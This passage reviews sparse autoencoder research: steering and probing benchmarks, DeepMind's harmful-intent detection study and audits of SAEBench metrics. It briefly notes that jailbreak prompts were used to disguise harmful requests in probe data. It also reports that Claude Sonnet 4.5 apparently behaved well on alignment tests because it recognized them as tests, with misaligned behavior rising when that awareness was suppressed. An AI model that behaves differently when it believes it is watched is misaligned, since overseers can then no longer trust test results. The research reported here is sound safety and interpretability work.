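Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that a chosen concept appears in the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The benchmark also tests how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text.

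| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest steering methods. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the steering direction.

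The concepts came from the published labels of the SAE latents, which should have favored the SAEs. But a language model wrote those labels, and many describe single tokens rather than broader ideas. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to this. Using labelled examples to choose latents raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, which supports their explanation. It did not improve steering, however, so the latent that best detects a concept may not be good for producing it.

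### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to their own concerns in AI safety, detecting whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. They used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model, and counted a request as harmful whether or not the model complied.

For training, the researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources and included harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers made both sets harder by adding text to some requests. They disguised harmful requests with jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals, and made harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words a request contained. The out-of-distribution set used additions that the probes had not seen in training.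 There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

The team expected SAEs to beat linear probes only on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on out-of-distribution data. The best single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and classified new examples of the same kind almost perfectly, but their performance fell more than the linear probes' did on out-of-distribution data. The team had predicted the opposite.

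The SAEs may have performed poorly because they had not been trained on real conversations, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed only about half the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better.

To test whether the SAE loses relevant information, the team also trained linear probes on its reconstruction instead of the original activation, with no limit on the number of latents involved. This lowered the AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 out of distribution (0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE). The loss was thus more than twenty times as large on unusual data, and a fidelity metric averaged over ordinary text would not reveal it.

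Because the baseline scored 0.999, the experiment could show that SAEs were worse or about equal, but not that they were clearly better.

### Why the SAE probes fell short

Smith and colleagues suggest four explanations and suspect that several apply.

1. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. In that case even a perfect SAE would fail, which would be a fundamental problem for the method. The idea may also just be vague, though it is then surprising that linear probes generalize so well.
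2. The concept may be simple while the SAE's latents capture its components imprecisely. Better SAEs could fix this.
3. The SAE may lack some of the necessary directions altogether, leaving the probe to approximate them with whatever latents it has. Better training might help here too.
4. The SAE may represent misleading patterns just as cleanly as meaningful ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the meaningful ones. Removing the misleading latents could help, but the team had in effect already done so by cleaning the data.

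The last possibility undermines the prediction behind the experiment. In hindsight, the researchers were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. A commenter on their post added that the model may have its own notion of harmful intent, slightly different from the one in the datasets. An SAE that captured the model's notion would score worse, even though it revealed something true about the model. That is a fair defense of SAEs as tools for studying models, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a reliable detector.

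The data cleaning also complicates the comparison. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before training the final probes, so SAEs contributed to the linear probes' success.

One latent similarly led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A vote among three language models differed from 25% of its labels. Another latent showed that AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end in a period, while human texts more often ended in a space. But the researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression revealed both problems.

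### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but said these results alone did not justify a change of direction. They also cited Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study on 113 datasets, Wu and colleagues' work on steering, and a 2024 study in which SAEs did poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. These results are not all independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. The team worried most that researchers had so rarely shown SAEs beating a good baseline, reasoning that such cases should have been easier to find if SAEs were a great step forward.

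The team decided to deprioritize fundamental SAE research, at least in the short term, and to keep SAEs as one tool among others. It planned to work instead on comparing versions of a model, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering. It thought SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

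The DeepMind researchers left open a return to SAEs if someone made real progress on the main flaws, and they did not say that SAEs are useless or that nobody should work on them. They admitted that they could not reliably tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They advised those who continued to put much less effort into the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more into understanding what limits SAEs on practical tasks. They named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

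### Better steering through better selection

The first replies concerned steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, others mainly affect what the model writes, and few do both. One latent that fires on the word "primary" failed to steer the model toward that idea, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair, by contrast, produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

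Their test for finding useful latents takes little compute. They list the tokens that a latent's decoder direction favors most, then amplify the latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how likely those tokens become. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents that passed a strict threshold gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers AxBench uses. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs at those layers, and about 1.07 for prompting.

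Only part of this gain came from the filter, because Arad and colleagues' unfiltered SAEs already scored 0.293 and 0.387. Each AxBench concept also comes from a particular latent, so filtering out latents seems to remove the concepts that are hardest to steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's performance with a different method. They matched latents to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. Prompting still did better. Their method also needs labelled data, whereas one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they do not, and they tested it only on concepts for which the SAE has a good latent. They regard steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, of limited use in production, and value it more as a way to check whether a latent's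 label is right.

Other researchers are still working on how to select latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) presents evidence that the latents most correlated with a behavior are not the best choice. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the crowding of decoder directions around a latent partly predicts how much steering it needs, though less well in deeper layers.

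### SAEs as tools of discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accepted most of the negative results but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. They pointed out that in probing and steering, the researcher names a concept in advance and can target it directly with labelled examples or a prompt. An SAE starts at a disadvantage in these tasks because it has lost some of the information in the activation. They argued that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to find out which concept matters, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. The answer may be a familiar idea, such as surprise, that nobody knew to look for.

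This distinction fits the results well, including the SAEs' help in cleaning datasets. It does not show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery, since logistic regression found the same dataset errors. Another commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that SAEs generate hypotheses better than methods that don't need access to a model's internals.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks gave a different defense in the same discussion. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He saw more value in cases where people know what they want to remove but cannot collect data that isolates it. He and his colleagues had used SAE latents to remove gender bias from a classifier of professions without gender labels. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well there, which made the example less convincing, but he thought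 the argument still held for harder cases.

### DeepMind's later course

In December 2025 the DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal and now judged methods by their results on concrete tasks. It called its own 2024 SAE work a tactical mistake because it had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity, and the team had learned little about what SAEs could do from lower reconstruction error. It still considered SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, such as representations of whether the model knows facts about a person or place. For researchers who already know what they are looking for, it recommended building a dataset to study it instead of using SAEs.

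Its main example came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model behaved perfectly on existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing that awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The DeepMind team had expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. The team also noted a partial counterexample: SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, though not when the text was only in English.

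The team nevertheless released a large new set of SAEs that month. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input and so help researchers trace a computation through several steps. The new SAEs use a Matryoshka loss and a penalty on high-frequency latents. For the chat models, the team fine-tuned existing SAEs on conversations, as it had in its study of harmful intent.

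The accompanying post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, repeats that fundamental SAE research is a low priority for the team, which hoped others would find the tools useful. In its public announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) proposed using the tools to audit and debug AI agents and to study problems such as hallucination and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

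## Audits of the new metrics, 2025 to 2026

SAEBench soon became the usual way to compare SAEs, so flaws in its metrics could lead researchers to favor the wrong designs. Researchers can test a metric indirectly even without knowing a language model's true features. They can apply it to SAEs that cannot have learned much, which should score badly. They can build artificial data from known features and check whether SAEs that recover more of them score higher. They can also repeat the test on the same SAE to see how much the score varies by chance.

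### SAEs with random parts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even a random model produces different activations for different words, so a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. A latent can therefore be interpretable without reflecting anything the model learned.

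Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but kept part of each SAE random. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start out random and can learn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
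- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing is the RAVEL test.

| | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
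| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). These figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on all three measures. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing. The abstract does not name the baseline that scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, but the main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

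"Match" is also too strong for many of the individual comparisons. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the tests could have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons. On two of the three layers, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on causal editing, about what an intervention with no effect would score, so those results provide little evidence about either kind of SAE.

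Latents in the soft-frozen baseline can learn a good deal about a feature despite their random starting directions. Each latent must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction w, so it can turn toward a perpendicular feature f and end up at 0.8w + 0.6f. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has almost no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but this only rules out learning the feature exactly.

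They also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, variance explained fell to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Holding the decoder directions closer to random ones therefore lowered the probing and causal editing scores only slightly. This does not show that random SAEs do well, because the encoder was free to learn. Causal editing still depends on the decoder, since its score was only 0.55 when the directions were frozen.

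### Artificial data with known features

The same paper tested SAEs on artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as is probably true of language, variance explained did not distinguish the four designs, which all scored about 0.71. But the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

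When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its partly random versions were again competitive.

SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of these features fire together or fire only when a more general feature is active. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because a real language model probably also has more features than any SAE has latents.

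Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction on this benchmark but recovered features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the features' directions overlap more. This reduced the variance explained by the other designs. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance than before, by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, but recovered the features even less well.

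Matryoshka SAEs showed the reverse pattern, but even their latents detected the true features with an average F1 score of only about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. Every feature in this dataset is a single direction, as SAE researchers usually assume, so the shortfall must come from the SAEs and their training rather than from a mistaken assumption about how models represent concepts.

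### Why the two papers disagree about Matryoshka SAEs

The data differ in two ways that matter for this design. In Korznikov and colleagues' dataset, features fire independently, so there are no general concepts for the first latents to learn. The directions also overlap more, because two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.04 in 768.

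But the data cannot fully explain the difference. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the hierarchy. And when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench itself, Matryoshka came last again. At an L0 of 20, its average similarity to the true features was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK. At an L0 of 100, it was 0.38, compared with 0.83 for TopK.

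They used their own training settings and did not test TopK. Their recovery score also allows several features to share a latent, whereas the original study matched features and latents one to one. The true L0 of the data is 34, well above one of their settings (20) and well below the other (100). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents in Matryoshka SAEs die at low L0, which could explain the result at 20 but not at 100. The success of Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data thus depends partly on how researchers train and score them.

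### When L0 is wrong

Researchers know the correct L0 for artificial data but not for a language model. In an earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that a badly chosen L0 makes an SAE learn the wrong features, because the SAE can improve its reconstruction by mixing features that tend to occur together.

For example, suppose a and b are perpendicular features of length 1. Both are present in 80% of inputs and only a in the other 20%, so the true L0 is 1.8. Now suppose an SAE has two latents but is limited to using one per input. If its decoder directions are a and b, it misses one feature whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.8. If they are a and (a + b)/√2, the error is zero. Training at an L0 of 1 therefore favors the dictionary with no latent for b. If both latents could fire at once, the correct dictionary, a and b, would also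 reconstruct every input perfectly.

Comparing designs by reconstruction at a fixed L0 does not reveal this problem. If the fixed L0 is too low, the design that mixes features most effectively can score best.

### Repeating the tests

In May 2026 Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench tests. He co-wrote SAEBench and was lead author of the study that identified feature absorption. The audit left out the unlearning test and the absorption test, which checks for a particular flaw rather than general quality.

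He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. From the standard deviation s of the scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to show a reliable difference. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2·s. Because he estimated s from only five runs, the 95% threshold is 2.78 × √2·s, or about 3.93s.

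| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, original version, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | about 0.03 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | about 0.06 |

At SAEBench's usual setting of 20 latents, the threshold for TPP is larger than the average score, so a single run on each of two similar SAEs cannot show which is better.

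The audit also followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs through training. A useful score should generally rise as an SAE learns. When the tests ablated 50 or more latents, SCR and TPP fell during training for all four. With 10 latents, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

To check the scores against known features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. He then measured the rank correlation between each score and how well an SAE's decoder directions matched the true features. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the SAEs in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.48 to 0.87 for sparse probing and about zero for TPP with 10 latents. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500.

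Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each variant had only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommended that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

The other tests also often failed to distinguish similar SAEs. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, with three training runs each. The choice of variant explained clearly more of the variation than expected by chance in only 7 of 34 scores. Four of the seven were basic measures, including squared error, variance explained and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and two versions of the 113-dataset probing test.

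Squared error was steadier than any of the newer tests. Differences in squared error among the four more varied SAEs were 14 times as large as its fluctuations during training, compared with 5 to 7 times for the 113-dataset probing test and 1.8 times for automated interpretability. The probing test was the most reliable of the newer metrics, probably because it uses far more datasets and tunes its classifiers more carefully. But steadiness alone does not make a metric valid, and squared error consistently favored the Matryoshka variant with the fewest nested reconstructions, much as older rankings had favored BatchTopK over Matryoshka.

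### What sparse probing can and cannot detect

Sparse probing tracked the true features on artificial data, but it barely separated trained SAEs from some of the partly random ones. A control experiment by Chanin helps explain why. He tested three SAEs on a reduced version of SAEBench: a trained SAE, a copy with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, and an SAE with random weights and the same L0.

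| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing uses only information about when latents fire, which depends on the encoder. Shuffling the decoder makes the SAE useless for reconstruction but leaves the probing score unchanged. Probing the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen SAEs therefore tested their encoders, which were trained in both cases.

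A random encoder does worse, but not as badly as one might expect. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Real probing tasks also involve broad concepts such as profession, for which many latents provide clues.

The result on artificial data is also weaker than it may appear. A rank correlation measures whether SAEs are in the right order, not how far apart they are. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. All 35 SAEs also had their encoders and decoders trained together, so a good encoder usually came with a good decoder. That is no longer true when the decoder is frozen. Sparse probing can therefore help compare normally trained SAEs, but a high score does not show that an SAE has found the model's features.

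SCR and TPP, by contrast, detected the damaged SAEs in this experiment, even though they are poor at ranking working ones.

### Which SAEBench findings still stand

Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs best on five metrics. Excluding SCR and TPP leaves absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Of these, absorption gives the finding its strongest support. The RAVEL score is steady, but nobody has checked it against known features, because the test needs a real language model.

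The findings that wider SAEs can be worse and that the Matryoshka advantage grows with size also still hold, because the absorption results support both. But the finding that Matryoshka SAEs improve at isolating concepts as they get wider came only from SCR. Their lack of an advantage in the smaller Pythia model also appeared only on SCR, so it may need no special explanation.

TPP scores are, puzzlingly, best at L0s above 400, which may also be a flaw in the metric. The advice to use an L0 of 50 to 150 has broader support because it was a compromise among several tests. It is still a rule of thumb, since none of those tests can identify the correct L0 for a language model.

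### Automated interpretability scores

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues examined automated interpretability by repeatedly scoring the same latents while changing the text collection, the random choice of example passages, the language model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of those descriptions. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and the Swiss open model Apertus-8B.

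For each change, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents. A share of 1 would mean every latent kept its score, and the researchers regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Detection, the kind of test SAEBench uses, was the steadiest of the four scoring methods they tried, with shares of 0.82 and 0.93 when only the wording changed. But when they drew new example passages from the same texts, the shares fell to 0.18 and 0.07. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

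A latent may reasonably score differently on encyclopedia articles and computer code, because it may be specific to one kind of text. But scores also changed between two similar collections of general web text, which is harder to explain this way.

These choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design, which contributed at most 11%. Averages are still useful because averaging cancels much of the noise in individual scores. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections, and Chanin found little noise in SAEBench's average over 1,000 latents. The instability matters more when using the scores to choose particular latents for steering, or when comparing averages from papers with different procedures. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single model as the judge and studied one layer of each model, so the exact shares may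 not apply elsewhere.

### Tests with labelled images

In June 2026, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues applied similar checks to SAEs for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They compared three existing metrics on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. One metric barely distinguished them, another failed on one of two datasets, and the third scored the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

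Their alternative starts with images that people have labelled in detail, such as photographs of birds with notes on the pattern of each body part. For each label, it finds up to three latents that together fire on the images with that label. Larger SAEs get better matches by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Sparse probing of language models has the same problem and could use the same correction.

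They then test the matched latents on pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image generator might change a bird's belly from solid to striped and leave everything else alone. The latents for stripes should switch on and those for a solid pattern should switch off:

score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

If the "striped" latents switch on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" latents switch off in 40%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

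On the bird images, larger TopK SAEs generally matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. Some of their latents had apparently matched a label by tracking something that often appeared alongside the labelled attribute. Klotz and colleagues found that medium-sized SAEs offered the best balance. This may not hold for language models, but the method could be used on pairs of sentences that differ in a single, labelled respect.
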